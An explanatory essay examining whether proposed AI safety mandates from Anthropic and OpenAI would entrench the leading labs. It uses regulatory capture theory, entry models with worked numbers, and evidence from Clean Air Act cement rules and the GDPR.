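# Do AI Safety Mandates Entrench the Leading Labs? Regulatory Capture and the Case for Binding Rules

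## What is regulatory capture, and why are AI companies accused of it?

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Economists and political scientists developed the idea from the history of industries such as airlines and trucking, where agencies that were supposed to restrain firms ended up protecting them. Since 2023, investors, officials and rival companies have accused the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) of regulatory capture, because several of those developers have asked governments for safety mandates, which are legal duties to take specified steps such as testing, reporting or outside audits. The critics expect these mandates to shut out smaller competitors. The developers reply that their technology is dangerous and that a promise made by one company does not bind the others.

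### The exchange of 30 November to 2 December 2026

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 30 November 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined a law for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. It rests on five principles, whose details Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on technology and investment, summarised:

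1. Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin to train it or use it internally, since an unreleased model can also go wrong, and thieves can steal it. They would disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Government agencies, or private testers that they license, would test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. Government could block a release or even an internal training run, through a defined administrative process.
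3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.
4. A waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI models help to build more capable AI models.
5. An agency would hold back models that reach a given level of capability without safety and security to match. In September Amodei had also considered a cap on the computing power that companies spend on capabilities research; he now prefers capability thresholds.

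Amodei suggested to Congress a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between completing a model and using it to develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the difference to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors while they work on safety; Anthropic had listed its shares on Nasdaq earlier that month. Amodei said the company may lengthen its waiting period, and it has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. A critic could still say that he wants the law to demand more than his company will do alone. Amodei would probably agree, since he argues that only legislation can bind everyone.

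As Parekh observed, the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a company from training a model even when no danger was imminent. Amodei also wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. Those two positions count against the suspicion that Anthropic wants protection from regulators and courts. They count less strongly against the suspicion that it wants protection from rivals, because differing state rules strain a small firm's legal budget more than a large one's.

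Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. The proposal calls for limits on how capable "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. They argued that cautious companies would fall behind without such limits. As an example, they cited OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models, and described the pause as costly.

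The OpenAI proposal is much less detailed than Amodei's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that it does not name a first limit, anyone to check compliance or a consequence for a breach. It also states no role for government. The education writer Stephen Downes, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), considered it an elaborate way of setting no limits.

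David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quoted his reason: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that such a scheme could not work for the many small custom models that businesses now run. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published on the website of the conservative magazine National Review, likewise described Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company.

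Sacks's claims about how much rules cost and which companies they would reach need different evidence. The fixed cost of complying with a rule, which does not grow with a firm's size or sales, does weigh more heavily on a small firm that has to pay it. But Amodei wrote about frontier models, while Sacks wrote about small custom ones. Neither supplied the definitions that would determine whether a company that adapts a model for its own staff has any obligations under such a law. Safety advocates have long warned about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, and not all of them want small models exempted.

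### What counts as capture

If Sacks is right on both points, and the rules would cost small developers more than they could afford, that would be a serious objection to the rules, but it would not by itself establish capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues at RAND and Harvard, sets a two-part test for capture. The policy outcome must go against the public interest, and industry influence on policymakers must have caused it.

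Each half of the definition excludes some cases. A legislature that passes a foolish law without any help from companies has made a mistake but has not been captured. Companies that lobby for a harmful rule and lose have not captured anything either. It is also not capture when companies press for a policy that benefits the public and get it. Wei and colleagues called some industry participation desirable, because regulators need technical knowledge that companies hold. In AI, a few firms hold so much of that knowledge that it is hard to see how anyone could write a competent rule without consulting them.

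A firm can profit from a law that also serves the public. A law requiring a smoke alarm in every flat, for example, benefits both the manufacturer and the tenants. The manufacturer's profit is a good reason to check whether the law requires more alarms than the risk of fire warrants, or specifies a design that only one firm makes. If it does neither, the profit is incidental. A firm's opposition is no better as evidence of whether a law is good, since firms resist good laws as well as bad ones.

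The two-part test also does not depend on motive. A rule could be harmful even if the executives who persuaded a government to adopt it sincerely feared their own technology, and it could be useful even if its backers were cynical. Some scholars do include intent in the definition. In their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss required that the industry mean to turn regulation away from the public interest. But intent is very hard to observe from outside, and a bad rule that drives a small developer out of business does that developer the same harm even if its competitor acted in good faith.

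On this test, the charge against the November proposals is a forecast, because there is no policy outcome yet to judge. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing, published in September, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Wei and colleagues cautioned that accusations made in the middle of a legislative debate can be premature. The state laws, however, are outcomes that Anthropic says it influenced. Amodei (2026) reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company helped to pass California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act and supported Illinois's SB 315, all of which require developers to disclose how they handle safety. Whether these laws are bad outcomes remains an open question.

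It is difficult to judge whether a rule serves the public interest in AI because people disagree about what that interest is. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. One rule can make a catastrophe less likely and also leave fewer companies in the market. People who think the risk is high will accept the loss of competition, while those who think it is low will see the rule only as a barrier. Much of the dispute over capture in AI is a disagreement about the size of the risk, although the participants tend to argue about one another's motives.

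### Why economists expect firms to seek regulation

The suspicion of companies that ask for rules has an academic origin in "The Theory of Economic Regulation", published in 1971 by the Chicago economist George Stigler. The paper challenged the usual assumption that governments regulate an industry to protect the public from it. Stigler proposed that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He analyzed regulation in terms of supply and demand. The state has a power to compel that firms lack, and firms will offer votes, campaign money and other support in exchange for using it.

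The theory depends on each firm having far more at stake than each customer. Suppose a rule lets five firms raise their prices and costs 100 million customers $3 a year each. The customers lose $300 million in total, and each firm gains about $60 million. That makes it worthwhile for a firm to hire lawyers, commission studies and get to know the relevant committee, while a customer who would lose $3 has too little at stake to read the bill. Because the gains are concentrated and the losses scattered, the firms organise and most customers never learn that the rule exists. A politician who sides with the firms wins active supporters and loses almost nobody.

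Stigler then asked what an industry would want from the state. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which claim a share of it until little is left for the old ones. If the state instead limits who may enter the market, the firms already in it can keep whatever they gain. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly the main interstate routes in the United States and had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He said industries also want price-fixing and the suppression of substitutes, as when butter producers worked against margarine.

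Of Amodei's five principles, the power to forbid training runs comes closest to the control of entry that Stigler described, because the agency could stop a newcomer before it had a product to sell. The waiting period looks much less like a benefit to incumbents. It would most affect companies whose models are already good enough to speed up their own research, including Anthropic.

The losers from regulation in Stigler's theory are also less vocal than the opponents of AI safety mandates, who include venture capital firms with billions of dollars invested and have organised without difficulty. That should make classic entry control harder to obtain in AI than it was in aviation. Organised opposition is only a partial protection, though, because investors speak for the startups they hold shares in. Companies that do not exist yet have no lobbyist, and neither do most of the researchers and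 hobbyists who work on freely available models.

Stigler explained why firms would want a protective rule but said less about how such a rule wins public approval. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, addressed this in 1983 with the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Laws in parts of the American South closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited because their legal competitors had to close. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could give the Baptists' reasons in public without mentioning the bootleggers' support.

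The Baptists in Yandle's story may have been right about drink. The story is useful for examining the details of a rule, because the two groups want different things from it. Baptists want people to drink less, while bootleggers care about who may sell alcohol, so a Sunday closing law that did nothing to reduce drinking would still suit the bootleggers. In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the story to AI in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", with safety campaigners as the Baptists and the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers.

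The fit is imperfect because in AI one person can play both roles. Amodei has written about catastrophic risk for a decade, and he also runs a listed company that might sell more if its competitors struggled with the rules. He acknowledged a version of this difficulty in November, when he wrote that Anthropic's strategy of setting an example for other developers works better if Anthropic leads the field, but that leading the field also speeds it up. Observers cannot separate his conviction from his commercial interest by studying him, so it is more useful to examine which clauses of the rules would reduce danger and which would only reduce competition.

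### Two kinds of capture that pull in opposite directions

Stigler described how established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out, which is now called classic capture. Carpenter coined the term "corrosive capture" for cases where firms obtain rules or enforcement weaker than the public interest requires. For example, a company might persuade legislators to drop a testing requirement, win an exemption for its own product, or make sure the responsible agency has no staff.

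In public argument about AI, "regulatory capture" nearly always means the classic kind. Wei and colleagues considered this usage too narrow, and most of the experts they interviewed worried more about weak rules or none. Someone who fears classic capture will want lighter duties and wide exemptions, while someone who fears corrosive capture will want strict duties and an independent body to enforce them. Either remedy can cause the other problem if taken too far. An exemption wide enough to spare every startup may also exempt a company whose models are dangerous, and an inspection regime may be so demanding that only the richest developers can pass.

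For this reason, the two November proposals are open to different charges. Sacks accused Amodei of the classic kind of capture, and a licence to train gives that accusation some basis. The same accusation is weaker against Altman and Brockman. Their memo would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before each capability threshold, but with no named checker or stated penalty, that duty would be a weak barrier to newcomers. If a legislature adopted their text unchanged, the more likely complaint would be corrosive capture, because the leading companies would have a standard they had proposed, measured on a scale they chose, with no one to enforce it. A badly written law could combine both faults if its paperwork were too expensive for small firms and its requirements did little to constrain large ones.

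### The accusation since 2023

The charge became common in May 2023, when Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Licensing is the textbook way to control who enters a market, and the head of the best-known company in the field was requesting it. Later that month, he and two co-founders qualified the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems. AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* reports their view that work on weaker systems should go ahead without licences or audits.

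Critics doubted that such a line would hold. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an op-ed in The Wall Street Journal after the Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board with no startup representatives. The firm claimed that the "true purpose" of the campaign for AI regulation was to suppress open-source work and deter young competitors, and it predicted that the requirements would begin to have an effect when an open model became a commercial threat. As a precedent it cited Microsoft, whose executives had once questioned the security of Linux, a free competitor to their own operating system. The precedent shows that a large company can use a safety argument against a rival, but not that the argument about AI is false. The op-ed offered little on that question beyond citing studies that found no greater risk in open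 models than in closed ones.

By October 2025, Anthropic was the main target. Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state legislation that he said was hurting startups. California had enacted SB 53 a few weeks earlier with Anthropic's support. Amodei usually answers that the laws his company backs spare small developers. He cites SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis in Lawfare, startups dispute that the exemption frees them from the burden.

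The proposals then became much stricter. Until 2026 Anthropic had asked mainly for transparency, because it thought the risks were still too unclear for more precise rules. In June Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft and called for an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse a release. He conceded that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and he warned that companies, such as the East India Company, have at times grown powerful enough to capture the state. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first call for slower development, listed regulatory capture among the accusations that his advocacy regularly attracts. Critics used almost the same words against binding control in 2026 as they had against disclosure rules in 2025. Their charge was now stronger,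 because a power to forbid training might keep competitors out, while a duty to publish a safety plan keeps out few.

The accusers have money at stake as well. Andreessen Horowitz said in its op-ed that it had invested billions of dollars in companies that sell to the Pentagon and had met thousands of startups building on open models. Sacks co-founded a venture firm. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of corporate accusations that seem to serve the accuser, citing statements by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. These interests do not refute the charge, just as profiting from a rule does not prove capture, and whether Sacks is right about fixed costs does not depend on what he owns.

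Critics on the left make a different complaint, and most of them want more regulation than Sacks does. In the New Republic article *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also told readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Twelve days later, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which they would roughly do so. Sacks objects to the burden that safety mandates would place on small firms. Noah and Karpf worry that the large firms would write the mandates, so even a law that placed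 no burden on startups would not address their objection.

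## How could a safety rule profit the firms that must obey it?

Companies that ask for a safety mandate would have to pay to comply with it, like everyone else. Sacks's remark about fixed costs explains why such a rule might hurt a small firm more than a large one, but not why the large firm would profit. If every developer pays and nothing else changes, every developer is poorer. An established firm gains only if the rule also lets it charge more or win customers, and the extra income exceeds what it spends on compliance.

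### How a cost can become a gain

A firm can weaken a competitor by selling below cost until the competitor closes, but it loses money in the meantime and may never recover it. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described a cheaper method. A firm gains an advantage if its competitors' costs rise by more than its own, relative to what each can bear. A competitor with higher costs sells less straight away, so the firm gains early, even if the competitor survives. The paper's examples include exclusive contracts, advertising races, an industry-wide wage deal that raised costs most for firms with many workers, and regulation. A compulsory product standard, they wrote, may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator", meaning the firm using the strategy.

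Their model has one large firm, which sets the market price, and many small ones, which accept that price and sell until the cost of one more unit, the marginal cost, reaches it. A rule that raises the small firms' marginal cost makes them sell less, and some of their customers turn to the large firm. The large firm profits if, at its old level of sales, the price rises by more than its own average cost. The rise in price is:

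price rise = rise in small firms' marginal cost ÷ [1 + e ÷ (f × (1 − s))]

Here e is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, f is the percentage by which the small firms' supply grows for the same rise, and s is the large firm's market share. Suppose e is 1, f is 2 and s is one half. The divisor is then 2, so a rule that adds $1 to the small firms' cost per unit raises the price by about 50 cents. The large firm gains if the rule adds less than 50 cents to its own average cost. If customers can easily do without the product, e is large, so the price hardly rises and the large firm has little to gain.

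Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, applied the theory to lobbying and concluded that a firm would most like a rule to burden rivals that have not yet entered the market. An established rival has spent money it cannot get back and stands to lose a stream of profit, so it will fight the rule. A potential entrant has less to lose, so it will spend less to defeat the rule, although its output would have hurt the incumbents just as much.

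Much of the cost of a safety mandate, such as writing a safety plan or hiring an evaluator, is fixed. A fixed cost gives a firm no direct reason to change its price, so the mechanism in the 1983 model does not apply. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, showed that higher fixed costs can still increase an incumbent's profit by reducing the number of competitors, even if the incumbent's own fixed costs rise by as much as its rivals' or more. Their proof relies on a feature of most models of competition among a few firms, which is that losing a competitor raises each remaining firm's profit by more when fewer firms remain. For example, each survivor gains more when the market goes from three firms to two than from four to three.

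### An example with two incumbents and one entrant

The Cournot model is a simple way to see the effect. Firms sell an identical product, and each decides how much to sell, taking the others' quantities as given. In a hypothetical market, the price is 100 minus the total quantity sold, and each unit costs 10 to make.

With two firms, each does best by selling 30 units. The price is 40, so each firm earns 30 per unit, or 900. With three firms, each sells 22.5 units, the price falls to 32.50, and each earns 506.25.

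A third company is deciding whether to enter a market with two incumbents. It would first have to spend 450, which for an AI developer might be the cost of training a competitive model. It expects to earn 506.25, so it enters and keeps 56.25 after the entry cost. Each incumbent also earns 506.25.

Now the government adopts a safety rule that costs every firm 100. The entrant would lose 43.75 by entering the market, so it stays out. The incumbents sell at 40, earn 900 each and pay 100 for compliance, which leaves each with 800, or 293.75 more than before the rule.

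The incumbents would accept a much more expensive rule on the same terms. Any cost of 56.25 or more keeps the entrant out, and the incumbents would rather pay it than face the competitor until it reaches 393.75, the difference between 900 and 506.25.

Small changes to the example turn the gain into a loss:

| Situation | What the entrant does | Each incumbent earns | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule; entry costs 450 | Enters and keeps 56.25 | 506.25 | 32.50 |
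| Rule costs every firm 100; entry costs 450 | Stays out | 800 | 40 |
| Same rule; entry costs 300 | Enters and keeps 106.25 | 406.25 | 32.50 |
| Same rule; entry costs 450; entrant exempt | Enters and keeps 56.25 | 406.25 | 32.50 |
| Same rule; entry costs 600 | Stays out, as it would without the rule | 800, against 900 without the rule | 40 |

A rule costing each firm 100 helps the incumbents only if the entrant must also comply and entry costs between 406.25 and 506.25. In that range, entry is profitable without the rule but not with it. When entry costs 300, the entrant can absorb the extra 100 and still enter, so each incumbent pays 100 and faces the same competition. Exempting the entrant has the same result. When entry costs 600, the entrant would stay out even without the rule, so the incumbents again pay 100 each and gain nothing.

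*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in a model where the incumbent's tool is openness (how much of its technology it shares) instead of regulation. When entry is cheap, the incumbent cannot keep a rival out by sharing less, and when entry is very expensive, it can share everything without attracting one. Sharing less deters the rival and lets the incumbent charge a monopoly fee only when entry costs are intermediate.

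This limits the capture argument but does not refute it. A $5 million compliance bill would stop a company about to spend $1 billion on training only if the company expected a profit of less than $5 million. But there are many possible entrants with different budgets, and almost any cost will deter some of them. The bill matters more to a company that spends $10 million adapting an existing model, if the law covers that company. Sacks was concerned about such coverage when he objected to a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ computing operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put that cutoff at about a hundredth of the computing power associated with leading models. Even then, excluding a small company benefits the incumbents only if it would have taken business from them.

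### Delay, licences, uncertainty and familiar standards

A rule can also discourage entry by causing delay, even if complying with it costs little. If approval takes three months and a startup with nothing to sell yet spends $20 million a month, its investors must provide another $60 million before it earns any revenue. An established developer can keep selling its current model while it waits.

However, which firms a delay hurts most depends on when the waiting period begins. A wait before a firm's first release hurts newcomers most. Amodei's plan instead puts the wait between one model and the next, which would slow the leaders and give other firms time to catch up.

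Limiting the number of licences can protect incumbents more than either costs or delay. If the government issues only two licences in the example, the incumbents earn 900 each even when entry costs nothing, however profitable entry would have been for the newcomer. Stigler thought industries wanted this control of entry most. A licence that any developer can obtain by passing a test adds a fixed cost and a delay, but a well-funded newcomer can still get one. *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of rules that would require official approval for frontier models, distinguishes the danger that larger companies might lobby to shape the process against smaller firms from the danger that the process might simply be too expensive for them.

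Critics tend to treat all licences as limits on the number of developers. In Econlib, Samuel Crombie and Jack Nicastro interpreted Altman's 2023 licensing proposal as an attempt to reduce the number of entrants by government order. They argued that the capital required already makes entry difficult and that regulatory capture would make it virtually impossible. The entry example supports part of this argument, since an added cost can keep out a company that could barely afford the first. But if the capital requirement alone keeps a company out, a licence brings the incumbents no benefit. The press description they quoted includes licences, safety regulations and tests, but no limit on the number of developers.

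Investors may also stay away because they cannot tell what the law will require. Suppose compliance costs nothing, but the regulator might refuse permission after the entrant has spent its 450. The entrant earns 506.25 if it gets permission and nothing if it doesn't. If the chance of refusal is above one in nine, its expected earnings fall below 450 and a cautious investor will not fund it. Incumbents are safer if their existing products already have permission. A clear law can help newcomers, because investors who know the standard in advance can at least estimate the chance of meeting it. They may prefer a demanding rule with a predictable test to a mild one that depends on an official's judgement.

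An incumbent can also profit from a standard that copies what it already does. Amodei's June proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require all frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage qualified independent evaluators. He wrote in November that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposed framework voluntarily and had begun working with embedded evaluators. If Congress made the company's methods compulsory, Anthropic would already have staff and procedures in place, while a competitor might have to build them from nothing.

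The gain in such a case can be larger than in the original example. If the two incumbents each spend 100 on safety by choice and the entrant spends nothing, each incumbent earns 406.25. A law that makes the same spending compulsory drives the entrant away and raises each incumbent's profit to 800, at no extra cost to them. The incumbents therefore have a strong commercial reason to support the law, though a company that sincerely believed in the precaution would support it too. The effect on a newcomer depends heavily on how the standard is worded. A newcomer can look for a cheaper method if it only has to show that dangerous capabilities are under control, but not if it has to reproduce one company's procedures.

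### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the safety rule does not improve the product. Salop and colleagues make the same simplification in their model of regulation, though they note that a cost increase might improve quality and hence demand. The omission is serious for AI, because a hospital or bank may pay more for a model that an outsider has tested. Suppose the rule makes customers willing to pay 5 more per unit. With three firms in the market, each now earns about 564 before entry and compliance costs. The entrant keeps 14 after paying the 450 and the 100, so it enters. A rule that creates enough trust can therefore let in a firm that its cost would otherwise keep out. The benefit may be greatest for an unknown company, since an established one already has a reputation.

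Reputation can also work in a newcomer's favour. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) modelled a market for language models in which incumbents face more pressure over safety than smaller companies do. This difference lowered the barriers to entry, because a smaller company could commit more safety violations without losing its reputation, but it also led to a race to the bottom on safety. A rule that held every developer to the same standard would take away the newcomer's advantage. That would remove one source of danger to the public, but also one source of competition, so the incumbents would profit.

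Unlike the products in the example, AI models don't all do the same job. An entrant with a cheap medical model might take few sales from companies that sell general-purpose assistants, so excluding it would bring them little profit but leave its customers with nothing comparable. The excluded firm can also be the more efficient one. Hviid and Olczak showed that an incumbent can use a fixed cost to keep out a rival with lower production costs, provided the gap is not too wide. This matters in AI, where a newcomer may enter because it has found a cheaper way to train or run a model.

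Compliance costs may also rise with capability, because a model that could help design a pathogen needs more tests and stronger security than one that sorts invoices. If the rule costs each incumbent 200 and the less capable entrant only 40, the entrant still enters and earns a profit of 16.25, while each incumbent's profit falls to 306.25. Such a rule protects the leaders poorly, unless an entrant must match their capability to win any customers and so faces the same cost of 200.

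The example also assumes that incumbents pay their entry costs only once, whereas frontier developers have to keep training new models. A weaker incumbent may be unable to raise enough money for both its next model and compliance. In Hviid and Olczak's model the firms are alike, so a firm that raises everyone's costs must count on another firm being the one to leave. A safety mandate that the two strongest developers could afford might eliminate the third or fourth, which is a reason to expect incumbents to disagree about how expensive the rules should be.

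### When a rule excludes rivals and is still worth having

A rule that shuts out new firms may still serve the public, just as a smoke-alarm law can benefit both tenants and manufacturers. Salop and colleagues suggested a limited test of why a rule exists. If the rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring its supporters a profit, observers can rule out that motive. Judging whether the rule is worth having still requires comparing its gains and losses.

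Economists often start from total surplus, which is buyers' gain from paying less than the product is worth to them, plus firms' profits after all costs. In the original example, the rule cuts buyers' gain from 2,278 to 1,800 but raises total surplus from 3,347 to 3,400, even though the incumbents spend 200 on compliance and even if the rule prevents no accidents.

The reason is that the entrant would take most of its sales from its competitors. It would sell 22.5 units, but the incumbents would cut their own sales by 15, so buyers would get only 7.5 extra units. Those units are worth about 197 more than they cost to make, and the entrant has to spend 450 to provide them. In *Free entry and social inefficiency*, Mankiw and Whinston (1986) proved that, leaving aside the need for a whole number of firms, too many firms enter any market where firms sell identical products above marginal cost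 and newcomers take sales from existing firms. In their version of the Cournot model, seven firms enter when three would be best. They concluded that an entry tax, such as a licensing fee, could improve matters. A fee is better than a compliance burden because the government keeps the money. In the example above, a fee of 100 on each firm would raise the total surplus to 3,600.

Defending an AI mandate on this ground alone would be rash. Mankiw and Whinston also showed that too few firms can enter when customers value variety, because a new firm does not collect the full value of the choice it adds. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014) generalised the finding of excessive entry in Cournot markets, but also found that too few firms enter when a newcomer leads the existing firms to sell more. Both kinds of entry may occur in AI. A tenth chatbot mostly takes users from the other nine, while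 a developer whose model enables a new kind of scientific work may enlarge the market for everyone.

Total surplus also gives equal weight to a dollar for shareholders and a dollar for customers. In the example, the incumbents together gain 587.50, while customers lose 478 and the entrant loses 56.25. A government that cares mainly about customers and bystanders would want the rule to prevent at least 478 worth of harm. Suppose the three unregulated firms would cause expected damage of 600 to outsiders, and the two regulated firms only 100. The rule then prevents 500, and the public is slightly better off despite the higher price. If the damage without the rule were 300, the rule would prevent only 200 and the public would be worse off, but the incumbents would still gain 587.50.

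A comparison for AI depends most on how much harm a rule prevents, which is also the hardest figure to estimate because the worst accidents are rare or have never happened. The number of developers may affect that figure too. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) argued that high training costs and low running costs push the market for the most capable models towards a few large producers. It suggested that these producers might take better account of safety risks, since competitive pressure can lead companies to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. It also warned against predatory pricing and lobbying that would keep new firms out. A comparison that counts fewer developers as a safety benefit must also count the slower innovation and political influence that may come with concentration, and there is no agreed monetary value for any of these.

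A legislator also has to compare a rule with other ways of preventing the same harm. Suppose a simpler set of tests gives equal protection but costs each firm 50 instead of 100. The entrant then joins the market and earns 6.25, the price stays at 32.50, and customers avoid the loss of 478. Total surplus is lower than under the expensive rule, for the reason Mankiw and Whinston gave, so the choice depends on how much weight the legislator gives to customers and to variety. Each incumbent would prefer the expensive rule, because it earns 800 under that rule and 456.25 under the cheaper one, a difference of 343.75. Hviid and Olczak warned regulators that firms have an incentive to "gold-plate" regulation and may not want officials to remove red tape.

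## What did uniform rules do to competition in other industries?

The rule in the Cournot example keeps the entrant out only if entry would be profitable without the rule and unprofitable with it. Good evidence on whether real rules fall in that range is scarce, because a uniform rule applies to every firm in an industry at once and leaves no unaffected firms there to compare. Researchers have to compare the industry with its own past, with foreign firms that the rule may also have affected, or with a model of what would have happened without the rule.

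### Cement plants and the Clean Air Act

In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The amendments required every large plant making Portland cement, the powder that binds concrete, to have an operating permit, which meant monitoring equipment, regular reports and a compliance plan. Anyone building a new plant also had to pass an extra environmental certification, which industry sources said cost $5 million to $10 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took 12 years to finalise the emission limits, so through the 1990s cement companies were paying for reports and tests, not cleaner kilns. Their obligations were therefore unusually close to the disclosure and audit duties now under discussion for AI.

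Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, studied the US cement industry from 1980 to 1999, a period that spans the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. He counted 15 entries before 1990 and four afterwards, while exits fell from 51 to six. Changes in demand could also have affected these counts, so Ryan modelled how each company decides whether to enter, expand or close given what its competitors do, and estimated the costs that would explain the observed decisions. He found that the average cost of entry rose 22%, from about $183 million before the amendments to $223 million after them, while the costs of running and expanding a plant hardly changed.

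He then simulated a typical regional market with two established companies and two possible entrants. All four companies were active in about 132 of 200 periods at the old entry cost, but in only 78 at the new one. The average price rose from about $66.80 to $68.40 a ton, customers lost about $63 million in present value, and the larger incumbent gained about $33 million. Its operating permit cost at most $10 million, so it came out ahead. Counting only the cost of equipment and permits would have suggested that the law hurt the incumbents. Ryan estimated the nationwide loss at $810 million or more.

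The cement study is the best evidence that a safety or environmental rule can have the effect Hviid and Olczak's theory of fixed costs predicts, but it has weaknesses. It estimates that entry costs rose by about $41 million, at least four times what the industry said certification cost. Delay and legal uncertainty could account for part of the gap. So could anything else that made it harder to build a cement plant in the 1990s, because the model has no unregulated cement market for comparison and attributes the whole change to the law. The margins of error are also wide. The incumbent's estimated gain of $33 million, for example, has a standard error of $19 million.

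The simulated loss of competition does not fade, since every new plant has to pass the certification. It is less clear whether the public got anything in return. Ryan left the benefits of cleaner air out of his calculation, and he knew of no company that had, by 2009, changed its production process because of the amendments. In the years he studied, the main environmental gain from the cement rules may have been that companies made slightly less cement.

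The incumbents profited because the extra certification applied only to new plants. An existing kiln can run for decades without it. Frontier developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months, so a duty to test each new model applies to the incumbents repeatedly. The cement result would carry over much better to an AI law that exempted models already on the market, or one that approved a company once and didn't require approval for its later models.

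### Data protection and the companies behind websites

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits how companies collect, share and use personal data, and firms that violate it can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. Critics of AI mandates often cite it as a rule meant to restrain the technology giants that helped them instead.

The best-known evidence concerns vendors, the outside companies that websites use to sell advertising, count visitors or play videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the vendors on more than 27,000 popular websites. Software loaded each homepage from a French internet address once just before the deadline and 13 more times by early December, recording every outside company the page contacted. In the first week after the deadline, the average site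 cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4, and cut advertising vendors the most.

Small vendors lost more than large ones. Johnson and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, which runs from near 0 for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17% for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25% for advertising vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

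Google and Facebook gained share in a shrinking market. Facebook's technology, for instance, was on 49.8% of the sites before the deadline and 45% a week later. The larger share is still an advantage over rivals, but it didn't come from winning customers.

The cause also differs from the fixed costs in Sacks's argument, because websites chose which vendors to drop. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors for their better product or lower legal risk. Concentration rose by about as much on sites without a consent tool as on sites with one, so visitors' choices do not explain it. Something similar could happen in AI even if a law exempted every small developer, since a hospital that fears liability may buy its model from the company with the largest compliance department.

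By the end of 2018, the average site had as many vendors as before, and overall concentration had returned to within 1% of its old level. Advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, remained 6.3% more concentrated. The study has no clean comparison group, because American websites with European visitors had to comply too, and it has only one observation from before the deadline. The sharp drop in the first week is therefore much easier to attribute to the GDPR than changes months later. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, by Peukert and colleagues, has data from 12 months before the deadline and also found that concentration rose and that Google benefited.

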